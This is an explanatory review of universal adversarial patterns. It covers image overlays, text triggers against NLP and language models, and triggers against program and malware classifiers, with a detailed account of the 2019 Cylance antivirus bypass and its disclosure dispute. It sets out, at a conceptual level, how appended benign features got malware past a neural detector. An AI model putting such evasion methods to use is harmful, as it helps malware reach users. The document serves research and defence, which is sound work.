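# Universal adversarial patterns against classifiers of programs

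## What a universal pattern is and how classifiers read programs

A universal adversarial pattern is a single fixed change that makes a machine-learning model err on a large share of the inputs it is added to, including inputs not used to find it. The idea comes from image recognition. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single faint overlay could change a model's label for most photographs. Researchers have since looked for the same weakness in models that classify computer programs. Some of these models are used in antivirus products to separate malicious software (malware) from ordinary software. Others help analysts read compiled code, or search source code for faults.

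### Tailored attacks and universal patterns

Most attacks on classifiers are tailored attacks. The attacker takes one input, works out which small change would carry it across the model's decision boundary (the border between one label and the next), and applies the change to that input alone. A second input needs a second calculation. With a universal pattern, one calculation serves for all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote the requirement down for images as two conditions on a change v:

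1. The size of v, by a chosen measure, stays within a limit ξ.
2. For an image x drawn at random, the model's label for x + v differs from its label for x with probability at least 1 − δ.

The researcher picks δ, so "universal" is a matter of degree, and a pattern that fails on a quarter of inputs can still earn the name. What matters is how often it works. Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, measured that with a success rate:

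success rate = |{x in X : f(x + v) ≠ y(x)}| / |X|

X is the set of tested inputs, f is the model, and y(x) is the correct label of x. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. For programs, the plus sign means that the edit has been applied to x.

An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to cause a specific one. The two are equivalent for a detector with only two labels, malicious and benign, because each program has only one wrong label. The distinction matters for a model that guesses a function's name, since an attacker may want one particular false name.

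When the pattern is a concrete piece of text, code or data that someone inserts, researchers call it a trigger. Triggers first became familiar through planted backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it responds to a secret trigger. A natural trigger has the same effect on a model trained normally, on clean data. *PELICAN* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues), a study of models that read compiled code, treats natural triggers as closely related to universal perturbations. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two have different origins: an attacker optimises a perturbation, which need not resemble anything real, while a natural trigger exploits a shortcut feature, meaning a surface feature that correlates with a label in the training data without being what the label means. This objection is about causes, and a natural trigger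 is still a universal pattern when judged by how many inputs it causes a model to misclassify. Chen and colleagues also find their triggers by optimisation, using trigger inversion, which searches a trained model for a short input that pushes many samples to one label. Auditors can run the same search, and a developer can feed the altered inputs back into training with their correct labels, a defence known as adversarial training.

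### Two meanings of transfer

The literature uses "transfer" both when a pattern works on new inputs and when it works on new models. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) specifies that a "universal" pattern is one that works across images, whether or not it works on other models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their overlays "doubly universal" because the overlays worked, to some extent, across both images and models.

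A change can have either property without the other. One change might fool five detectors about a single program but fail on every other program, while another might work on nearly every program but only against the detector on which the attacker found it. Testing whether a change carries over to new inputs requires programs that the search never used, and testing transfer between models requires a second model. Below, "transfer between models" always means that a change found on one model also works against another.

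### What the models receive

Before a classifier can process a program, other software must convert the file into numbers, and that conversion determines which edits the model can detect. *SoK* (2026), a review of 246 papers on machine learning for compiled programs, distinguishes four forms of input: numeric descriptors, sequences, graphs and images.

The simplest input is the file itself. A compiled program is a string of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and some detectors read that string directly. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists other common inputs for Windows programs, including readable text inside the file, facts from its header (size, number of sections) and the operating-system functions it calls. A common encoding is a checklist. For example, one Windows dataset that Labaca-Castro and colleagues used turns each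 program into 22,761 zeros and ones, one per system function, where 1 means that the call is present. This encoding does not record the order or frequency of the calls.

Models that need to follow the code more closely take machine instructions as input. An instruction consists of an operation and its operands, which are the registers, constants or memory locations it acts on. *On the Role of Pre-trained Embeddings in Binary Code Analysis* (Maier, Weißberg and Rieck, 2025) compares several ways of splitting instructions into tokens, the units that a model reads. One method keeps each instruction whole, others separate the operation from its operands, and the finest keeps even the brackets and commas. A table then assigns each token a list of numbers. In one of the paper's set-ups, the vocabulary holds 2,048 entries: the 2,046 most frequent tokens, a filler, and one entry for all rarer tokens.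 Many systems also replace constants and addresses with placeholders. Swapping one rare token for another, or one constant for another, therefore doesn't change such a model's input, so a pattern has to consist of changes that remain after the conversion.

Source-code models receive the text that programmers write, including names. Renaming a variable consistently changes the tokens the model receives without changing how the program runs, which is why Chen and colleagues concentrated on variable and function names.

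Malware detection is the most common use of these models in *SoK*, with 41 papers. Another 37 concern code similarity, which includes deciding whether two compiled functions came from the same source. Smaller groups of papers try to recover information that is useful to human readers but lost in compilation, with 8 on the types of variables (number, pointer, text) and 6 on finding where functions or instructions begin. These counts measure research attention, not deployment. Zhang and colleagues point out that security firms build recovery tools for human analysts, who may overlook an attack if the recovered function names are wrong. For source code, Chen and colleagues tested models that detect defects, find code to match a query, summarise code or repair it.

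### Feature space and program space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formal account of the gap between a program and its description. A feature mapping φ turns a real object z into a vector of numbers x = φ(z). The vectors make up the feature space, and the real objects make up what the paper calls the problem space. For software, "program space" is a plainer name.

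The gap hardly matters for pictures. An attacker can work out better pixel values, keep each between 0 and 255, and get a picture that opens normally, though it may look slightly odd. With programs, converting the changed vector back usually fails. Different programs can share one vector, and many vectors match no program, so no formula leads from a desired x back to a working z. Changes can also fail against a model that reads raw bytes, even though its input is practically the file, because altering one byte of an instruction can leave something that the processor does not recognise as an instruction.

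Attacks on program classifiers therefore need behaviour-preserving changes, which alter how a program looks but not what it does. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things any such attack must specify: which edits are available, which behaviour must survive, how plausible the result must look to a person, and which routine clean-up steps (removal of unused code, for instance) it must withstand. Preserving behaviour is hard to verify because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Researchers either use edits that are safe by construction or run tests before and after the edit, so a paper's claim that behaviour is preserved often means only that the program passed the tests.

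An attacker can usually add material to a program but cannot remove much without breaking it. How much this limits the attacker depends on the features. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, used a Windows dataset in which only 17 of 2,381 features could be changed safely. For an Android dataset, they assumed that an attacker could switch on any of 16,978 features, which is generous to the attacker. An edit also rarely changes only one feature, and Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features.

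A detector may flag every working variant of some programs, and *Phantomware* (2026) states formally that no search method can then find an evading one. This would not happen in an unconstrained feature space if the detector called at least one vector benign, because the attacker could move to that vector. A universal pattern can never beat the best possible tailored attack under the same restrictions, because a tailored attack could use the same edit on any program that the pattern gets past the detector.

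### A toy classifier

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a program's features and flags the program when the total is above 0. Features associated with malware have positive weights, and those associated with ordinary software have negative weights. Five malicious programs score 0.5, 1.2, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.1, so the detector flags all five. The attacker then adds the same three features to each program. Each feature has a weight of −1, so together they lower every score by 3.

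| Score before | Score after | Still flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | no |
| 1.2 | −1.8 | no |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | no |
| 2.6 | −0.4 | no |
| 4.1 | 1.1 | yes |

Four of the five programs evade the detector, a success rate of 80%. If the program that scores 2.6 already has one of the three features, adding that feature does nothing, so its score falls by only 2, to 0.6, and the detector still flags it. The success rate drops to 60%. A tailored attack would have picked a different feature for that program, if another one worth −1 was available.

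The pattern works on so many programs because it moves all five scores in the same direction. This is always true of a linear classifier like this one, because a feature carries the same weight in every program. In a neural network, a feature's effect can depend on what else the program contains, so a set of features that lowers one program's score might raise another's. A shared direction isn't enough if the scores are too high. If five other programs scored exactly twice as high (1.0, 2.4, 4.0, 5.2 and 8.2), the same −3 would bring only two below the threshold. For a linear classifier without overlaps, the success rate is the share of programs whose scores the pattern can bring below the threshold, so it depends on how the scores are distributed above it.

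Overlaps were rare on the linear malware detectors that Labaca-Castro and colleagues studied. The features most typical of ordinary software seldom appear in malware, so tailored and universal attacks mostly added the same features and did about equally well.

The toy example also shows how much the success rate depends on which programs are counted. Suppose the detector had already missed five more malicious programs, and the attacker adds the pattern to all ten, with no overlaps. Labaca-Castro and colleagues count every error after the change, old and new, which gives nine out of ten, or 90%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count only labels that change, which gives four out of ten, or 40%. Dividing those four by the five programs that the detector originally flagged gives 80% again, for the same attack. Chen and colleagues print a formula that divides the number of newly converted samples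 by the number of all clean samples, so samples that already have the target label lower the rate. Success can also be defined more strictly. Yang and colleagues pair the malware detector with a second model that picks out programs unlike the training data for human inspection, and their overall rate counts an attack only if it gets past both.

### What an attacker knows and what reuse saves

An attacker needs some information about the model to find a pattern. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attackers by how much they have. An attacker with full (white-box) access knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data, and can calculate which change would affect the output most. Such access is plausible for tools that analyse compiled code because many of them run on the user's own computer, as Zhang and colleagues note.

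An attacker who can only query the model submits inputs and observes the outputs. If the model returns a score, the attacker can see whether each change helped slightly, but if it returns only a label, the attacker learns nothing until the label changes. According to NIST, recent label-only attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with no access to the model trains a substitute, finds a pattern that works against it, and hopes the pattern transfers to the original model. Many studies fall in between. Yang and colleagues, for example, gave their attacker a tenth of the programs in the victim's original training set but no direct access to the victim's models.

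An attacker can reuse a universal pattern, which spreads the work of finding it over many programs. Let K be the work of finding the pattern, a the work of applying it to one program, N the number of programs and r the success rate. The average work for each program that gets through is then (K + aN) / (rN), and the share due to K shrinks as N grows. As an invented example, suppose a tailored attack takes 1,000 queries per program and always works, while a universal pattern takes 20,000 queries to find, none to apply, and works on 80% of programs. Both take 1,000 queries per success at 25 programs, but at 1,000 programs the universal pattern takes only 25. Labaca-Castro and colleagues argue that this suits criminals who sell malware as a service, since they want to disguise as many programs as possible at the lowest cost for each.

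Reusing a pattern sometimes saves little computing time. In 2019, Pierazzi and colleagues built tailored Android attacks in a few minutes per app on average, with full knowledge of the detector. Reuse helps more when access to the model is limited, because once someone has found a pattern, applying it takes no further queries or knowledge of the model. People who couldn't have found the pattern themselves can therefore still use it.

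## The first universal patterns, in images and text

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. To find an overlay they needed full access to one network and a sample of images, usually 10,000, or about ten per category. The procedure starts with an empty overlay, v = 0, and goes through the sample one image at a time:

1. If v already changes the network's label for this image, go on to the next image.
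2. Otherwise, calculate the smallest further change that carries the image, with v on it, across the decision boundary, and add that change to v.
3. If v now exceeds the size limit ξ, bring it back within the limit.

The passes continue until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the sample, 1 − δ. The procedure isn't guaranteed to reach that share, because a change made for one image could undo the effect on the previous one, and step 3 keeps trimming the accumulated changes. Surprisingly, it worked on every network they tried.

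### Results on six networks

In the main tests, an overlay could change each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers added each overlay to 50,000 images not used in the search and measured the share whose label changed.

| Network used to find the overlay | Sample images | Unseen images | Unseen images, five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
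| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The overlays did almost as well on unseen images as on the sample. An overlay made from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. Overlays made for one model were less effective on others, and the results varied. They transferred best between similar designs such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

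Size alone doesn't explain these results. The researchers compared the overlays with random noise using a different measure of size, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An average image measures about 50,000, and they limited the overlay to 2,000. On CaffeNet, the universal overlay changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same size changed 10%.

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, ran the 2016 procedure on a partly different set of networks with equivalent size limits. Under the per-pixel limit, error rates on unseen images were 73.8% for Inception-V3 and 87.9% for ResNet-152. These figures probably include images that the networks misread even without an overlay, since Inception-V3 was wrong on about 23% of clean images. They also trained a second network to generate a new overlay from random numbers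 each time, and these overlays worked about as well as those from the 2016 procedure or somewhat better. A vulnerable network therefore has many universal patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already noticed this when they shuffled their sample and got overlays that barely resembled each other.

Retraining is a less useful defence because many universal patterns exist. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training VGG-F with a pool of ten overlays mixed into the images, the success rate of a newly computed overlay fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round of this training, it rose to 80.0%.

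### Directions that many images share

The 2016 explanation starts from attacks tailored to individual images. The smallest change that flips an image's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so its direction shows how the boundary is oriented near that image. If the boundary's orientation near one image were unrelated to its orientation near others, no single overlay could do much better than random noise. Random noise would need a size of about 20,000 to flip most images, ten times the size of the universal overlay. The formula behind that estimate says noise must be larger than a tailored change by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of values in an image. Since d is roughly 150,000, a typical tailored change has a size of only about 50, making the universal overlay about 40 times larger.

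Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these directions for many images on CaffeNet and applied singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of a collection they account for. A few directions accounted for far more of this collection than they would of a random one. The researchers then tested the top 100 directions by adding a random combination of them, with a size of 2,000, to images not used in the calculation. This changed nearly 38% of the labels.

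That is almost four times the rate for ordinary noise, even though nobody had optimised the overlay, so the shared directions clearly matter. It is still well short of 85%, and the researchers attributed the gap to their procedure, which looks for the best direction instead of a random one.

A year later, in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) argued that this account was incomplete. They assumed that the boundary is flat near each image, that every image lies at distance 1 from it, and that the shortest directions from the images to the boundary all lie in a space of m dimensions. Under these assumptions, some overlay with a size on the order of √m will change the labels of most images, provided that the attacker may either add or subtract it. For a linear classifier with L labels, m = L − 1, which allows very small overlays. In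 deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of labels, and the size guaranteed by the theorem is too large to explain the overlays that researchers find.

The revised account adds curvature. If the boundary bends around an image, a move that would run parallel to a flat boundary hits the curved one. The 2017 paper proves that small universal patterns exist when the boundary bends this way along the same directions for most images, and that sharper bends allow smaller patterns. Its main test used LeNet, a small network, on small pictures in ten categories. The researchers identified the most curved shared directions from 100 images, and random combinations of a few of them fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. The 2016 procedure needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well, and combinations based on the account that assumes a flat boundary did worse.

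This version also explains two of the earlier observations. The curved directions allow many different overlays, so a network retrained against ten of them is still vulnerable to others. Two networks can also share some of these directions, as LeNet and a second small network did, which would allow overlays to transfer between models. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that images largely shared their curved directions, and concluded that universal patterns follow directly from this.

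### What the overlay contains

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared a network's full lists of category scores for a photograph, a targeted universal overlay, and the two together. The combined scores closely followed those for the overlay and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph. When the change was tailored to a single photograph, the photograph had more influence than the change. They concluded that a universal overlay carries strong features of its own and that the photographs act as background noise. If so, an attacker shouldn't need the original training photographs to build an overlay, and overlays built on unrelated images did perform comparably to the best existing ones. The 2016 results also fit this reading, because most images ended up with one of a few labels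 even though the procedure didn't target any label.

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), Park, Wei and colleagues magnified universal perturbations and found recognisable pieces of the target category in them, such as birds and dogs' heads. These perturbations still had some effect when shifted across the image, whereas perturbations tailored to a single image did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels.

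A pattern that has to work on every image seems to rely on a narrower set of features than a change tailored to one image. Park and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels matched only the added change and not the picture. In a task with ten categories, the best network trained with tailored changes classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for the best one trained with universal changes. Universal changes also transferred less well to other networks, so an attacker who wants a reusable pattern may have to accept weaker transfer between models.

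The geometric and feature accounts can both be true, since a direction along which the boundary bends may also resemble a category. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the shared directions as one of several explanations of adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes a newer explanation, based on the fact that networks pack many features into limited space, so activating one disturbs others. In an artificial setting, the transfer of attacks between models rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features converged. That result concerns adversarial examples in general and doesn't by itself explain why one change would work on many inputs.

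### One word in front of a sentence

The causes are easier to inspect in text, because the pattern consists of words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short triggers that push a model towards a chosen answer on any input. Their clearest case is natural-language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They placed a single word in front of the second sentence. They used two models, ESIM and DA, to search for these words, and kept a third, DA-ELMo, to test whether the words also worked on it. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, over the five best words for each type of pair.

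| Correct answer | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The models started at between 80% and 91% accuracy and lost almost all of it on entailment pairs. The paper's headline figure is a fall from 89.94% to 0.55%. A few of the words are negative, and adding a negative word to the front of a sentence might change the correct answer, but other words with no such meaning lowered accuracy just as much.

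Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to the dataset, SNLI. The way people construct such datasets can leave accidental links between words and labels. A standard measure of such a link is pointwise mutual information, which for a word w and a label c is

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is how often the word and label occur together, and p(w) and p(c) are how often each occurs at all. The value is zero when the word and label are unrelated. The trigger words scored very high for the labels they pushed models towards, and one had the highest score of all.

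In a second test, the researchers skipped the search and took high-scoring words for "contradiction" straight from the dataset. Three of these words cut the DA model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%. Someone with the training data but no access to any model could therefore have found a universal trigger. Contradiction pairs were harder to attack. The researchers suspect a different bias there, in which models tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed word can't increase that overlap in every pair.

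The explanation works less well for reading comprehension, where a model picks the answer to a question out of a paragraph. The trigger contained a false answer, and it succeeded if the model returned exactly that answer. On the model used in the search, success rates ranged from 31.6% for "why" questions to 48.3% for "who" questions, and on three other models from 4.2% to 49.7%. Triggers assembled from words that often appear near real answers were, at best, slightly better than the false answer alone. The models seem to have relied partly on matching the type of answer to the question word. When the researchers deleted everything in the question except that word, the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

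### Newer models

The effect persists in networks and methods newer than those of 2016 and 2019, although recent papers measure success differently. In vision, *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares the 2016 procedure with later ones. With only 500 sample images, the old procedure changed 48.7% of labels on AlexNet and the new one changed 96.1%. Transfer to another network remained harder. When overlays were found on AlexNet with more images and then applied to ResNet-152, the old procedure changed 22.1% of labels and the new one changed 38.9%. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) has a broader goal, which is to find a single change that works across images, datasets, models and tasks for CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text.

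For models that answer questions about pictures, an untargeted success rate is a poor guide to what a targeted attack could do. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, combined two published attacks against four open models and compared 6,615 pairs of answers, with and without the attack. The answer changed in 66.4% of pairs, but any trace of the content that the attacker wanted appeared in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the exact wording in two. The 66.4% averages one model, BLIP-2, which accounted for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, with three others that changed theirs at least 99% of the time.

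In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested four open language models with seven to nine billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They fixed one trigger per model before looking at any benchmark question. Scores fell by 40.2 percentage points on average, and fell in 35 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs. Triggers from the 2019 method did no harm on average (scores rose by 0.4 points), so the old weakness has not simply persisted in modern models. In a sample of worsened answers, the failures differed by model: one mostly gave replies that were far too short, another mostly went off task, and a third mostly gave wrong answers in the proper form. All four models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

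In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a current commercial product from TypeSafe that answers a developer's question about a document with probabilities instead of text. For each of nine datasets, they used ten documents to search for one short trigger, then tested it on new documents, counting only those that Jev had classified correctly and confidently. The triggers flipped 114 of 264 decisions (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. When moved to a dataset with a different question, a trigger flipped 18% of documents on average, but one trigger flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets.

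Text classifiers also remain vulnerable to the original method. In the small study *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it to cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 9%. But their triggers were openly insulting words, which Wallace and colleagues had excluded from their own sentiment tests. A review that opens with an insult may no longer be positive. Even repeating one plain negative word cut accuracy to 38%. Retraining on triggers raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%.

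### From pictures and sentences to programs

Programs have more in common with text than with images. A search on images can change a pixel in small steps, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Wallace and colleagues therefore had to estimate which whole word would help most and then measure its actual effect. Bytes, instructions and variable names pose the same problem.

The size limit ξ is harder to translate to programs. In a picture, it is a proxy for what a person would fail to notice. For text, *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits the number of words an attack may replace. Length matters a great deal. In the 2019 sentiment tests, one added word cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. With a compiled program, hardly anyone looks at the bytes, and a file can often grow considerably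 and still run as before. A large addition might therefore succeed just because it outweighs the original content. To rule this out, the image study used random noise of equal size as a control, and the Jev study used a neutral note. A study of programs needs a similar control, such as inserting the same amount of unremarkable material in the same place.

An edited program must still run and behave as before, a requirement that does not apply to pictures or text. This limits the search for adversarial patterns, but it makes the correct label easier to defend. Malware that behaves as before is just as malicious, so a new verdict of "benign" is always an error. The correct label is less certain for edited text, because changing a word can alter what a sentence means.

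Both main explanations could apply to programs. A linear malware detector is the extreme case of shared directions, with m = 1. The dataset explanation requires only shortcut features, and compiled code contains many features that could serve as shortcuts.

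## The Cylance antivirus bypass of 2019

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, showed that one fixed addition could get most of the malware they tried past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance. The product relied on a neural network to separate malicious programs from benign ones. The addition consisted of material typical of one benign program. It did not change the malicious code, and the altered files still ran. Nobody had tampered with the model's training, so the addition was a natural trigger.

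### From disclosure to the CERT note

Skylight Cyber published the result on 18 July 2019 in *Cylance, I Kill You!*, without telling Cylance beforehand. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance’s AI-Based Antivirus*, Cylance first said it was checking whether the bypass was real or came from a misconfigured product. It soon confirmed the problem and promised an automatic fix within days.

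On 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced that it had fixed its cloud scoring and would release new software for customers' own machines in the next few days. It also rejected the word "universal", saying that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws, published the note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) on 1 August. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, pointed users to it a day later in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). The CERT note lists the product as affected "prior to July 21, 2019" and includes a vendor statement that the flaw was "fully remediated".

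In an update on 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home version. The vendor had told the researchers that the enterprise version was fixed, but they had no way to check.

### Why the added features won

The product scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign), so attackers wanted a higher score, unlike with the toy classifier above. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports how the bypass changed some files' scores. WannaCry, the ransomware that hit hospitals around the world in 2017, went from −1,000 to 545, and Mimikatz, a hacking tool, went from −799 to 998. The average across 384 malicious files rose from about −920 to 630.

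An average rise of 1,550 points is more than three-quarters of the scale. No file could start below −1,000, so if every score had risen by that much, all would have ended well above zero. The product still flagged roughly one in six files, so the same addition must have raised some scores much less than others, as can happen with a neural network.

The features were good evidence in their original setting, since the real benign program has them. The mistake was giving them enough weight to cancel strong evidence of malice elsewhere in the file.

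The bias seems to have come from an effort to prevent false alarms. Vice reported that Cylance had made exceptions for some legitimate software that its engine might otherwise flag. Ashkenazy thought exceptions were odd in a machine-learning product but understandable, and blamed the extra weight that the scoring gave to such software. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist and the architect of the engine, conceded that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of what the model had learned from benign files. The vendor's design choices therefore probably contributed to the bias, so it can't be attributed purely to a shortcut the model picked up from its training data. CERT/CC also called some of those choices uncommon, but considered the over-reliance on specific details a common weakness of machine learning.

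Skylight's post describes no control in which the researchers added the same amount of unremarkable material, so its tests alone can't rule out that volume had some effect. Volume is an unlikely explanation, though, because the vendor attributed the error to manipulation of "a specific type of feature" in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. According to Skylight's September update, material from other benign programs worked just as well, which suggests that the bias extended beyond a single program.

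Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures (patterns that identify known malware) and hand-written rules, although the machine-learning verdict took precedence. To test whether any other defence would stop altered files, the researchers ran some on virtual machines with the product switched on, and it didn't stop them. This weakens the vendor's point that the bypass affected only one component, at least for the configuration that Skylight used. A stricter configuration might have worked better. According to the IT services firm Integris IT, Cylance advised customers to set its memory protection and script control to block threats.

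### The conflicting success rates

Published accounts of the bypass give several success rates, most of which come from two runs on the same 384 files, although the accounts seem to describe one experiment. The researchers had downloaded the files from online malware collections.

| Reported rate | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Skylight Cyber | Ten leading malware programs of May 2019 |
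| 88.54%, or "close to 90%" | Skylight Cyber | 384 files, with a larger dose of the added material |
| Over 83%; about 84% | SecurityWeek; Vice | 384 files, apparently with the ordinary dose |
| About 85% | CERT/CC | "Malicious files tested", number not given |
| 50% | BlackBerry Cylance, through CERT/CC | "Bypass creation success rate" in an internal test, sample not given |

The runs were separate, since the altered files had an average score of 630 in the run that Vice described and 750 in the one with the larger dose. The 88.54% corresponds to 340 files. "Over 83%" and "about 84%" both fit the other run if its count was 321 or 322 files. CERT's 85% is probably the same result, rounded. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* repeated the higher figure as "almost 90 percent" without mentioning the larger dose, which helps explain why the accounts seem to disagree.

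These percentages are shares of all 384 files, including any that the product had already misjudged. There can't have been many of those, because the lowest possible score was −1,000 and the average before the change was −920, so at most 30 files could have started above zero. If zero was the dividing line, excluding 30 such files would lower the 84% only to about 82%.

The vendor's 50% is harder to interpret. The company may have used different malware, another configuration or another version of the addition, and a "bypass creation success rate" might count attempts to build a bypass instead of files. CERT/CC didn't try to resolve the discrepancy, because at either rate an attacker could easily find a file that evaded detection.

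The lower figure also doesn't settle the argument over the word "universal". The researchers meant that the same addition worked on almost any malicious file, while the vendor objected that it didn't defeat every component in all circumstances. Universality is a matter of degree, so an addition that works on half of unrelated files can still qualify.

### The patch and what CERT expected of it

BlackBerry Cylance described three changes. It added controls to the parser, the software that extracts features from a file, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It altered the model to detect when some features had too much influence. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

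In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy had predicted that the company could soon block the known pattern, but that attackers would easily defeat the block. He thought a proper repair would require choosing different features, retraining the model and validating it again. He also told Vice that the bias was there for a reason, so removing it might bring the false alarms back. Permeh expected retraining to be quick once he had the details. The company's three measures go beyond blocking one known pattern, and the third is close to part of what Ashkenazy wanted, but the company's description doesn't make clear how much retraining it did.

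CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the reported pattern and make similar ones harder to find, but not to end the problem. It judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It argued by analogy, since Cylance's model was a neural network and researchers had already fooled neural networks that recognise faces or read road scenes. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would limit attackers more than images do. Given that lack of evidence, "almost certainly" is strong wording, and the claim goes beyond what the Skylight tests could show.

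In a separate note, CERT/CC takes the same view of machine learning generally, warning that models of this type "can always be fooled or manipulated" by an adversary who can interact with them.

CERT/CC told customers to install the patch and to have other systems, such as a mail server or web proxy, inspect files before they reached a computer. It advised developers of security products to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with publicly available attack toolkits. Skylight, despite its dispute with Cylance, also recommended combining methods, using machine learning mainly for unknown files and older techniques to check its results.

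### Was it a vulnerability?

Security researchers customarily give a vendor time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Zini told SecurityWeek that Skylight hadn't done so because it considered the finding a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and prior disclosure was less common for bypasses. Skylight held back the material an attacker would need and gave Cylance the technical details after publication. Ashkenazy said the target was the industry's faith in "pure AI" protection and Cylance was just the test subject.

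BlackBerry Cylance complained that the researchers had gone public "without prior notification". *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) called the disclosure completely irresponsible but granted that Skylight had a point about the product. Integris IT, a self-described fan of Cylance, objected that publishing before notifying the company put users at risk.

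The researchers' best answer to the charge of endangering customers was that they had withheld the material, and Zini had said that they never intended to release it. Seven weeks later they released it at a conference in Sydney and reported that the home edition was still exploitable. This time the vendor had advance notice of the flaw, but home users no longer had the protection that Skylight had cited in July.

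The vendor called the flaw a vulnerability, and CERT/CC handled it as one. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who wrote the CERT note, later wrote *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* with two colleagues (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". An antivirus product that passes known malware after a trivial edit seems to fit that definition, whether the fault lies in ordinary code or in a trained model.

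The label has practical consequences because scanning tools and patching rules depend on the identifiers that software flaws usually receive from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Spring and colleagues explain that US rules require federal civilian agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean flaws with a CVE identifier. The programme's rules, as quoted in the paper, require it to accept an issue as a vulnerability if the product's owner does. Cylance accepted the bypass as a vulnerability, but the CERT note lists no CVE identifier for it.

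### Cylance and other antivirus products

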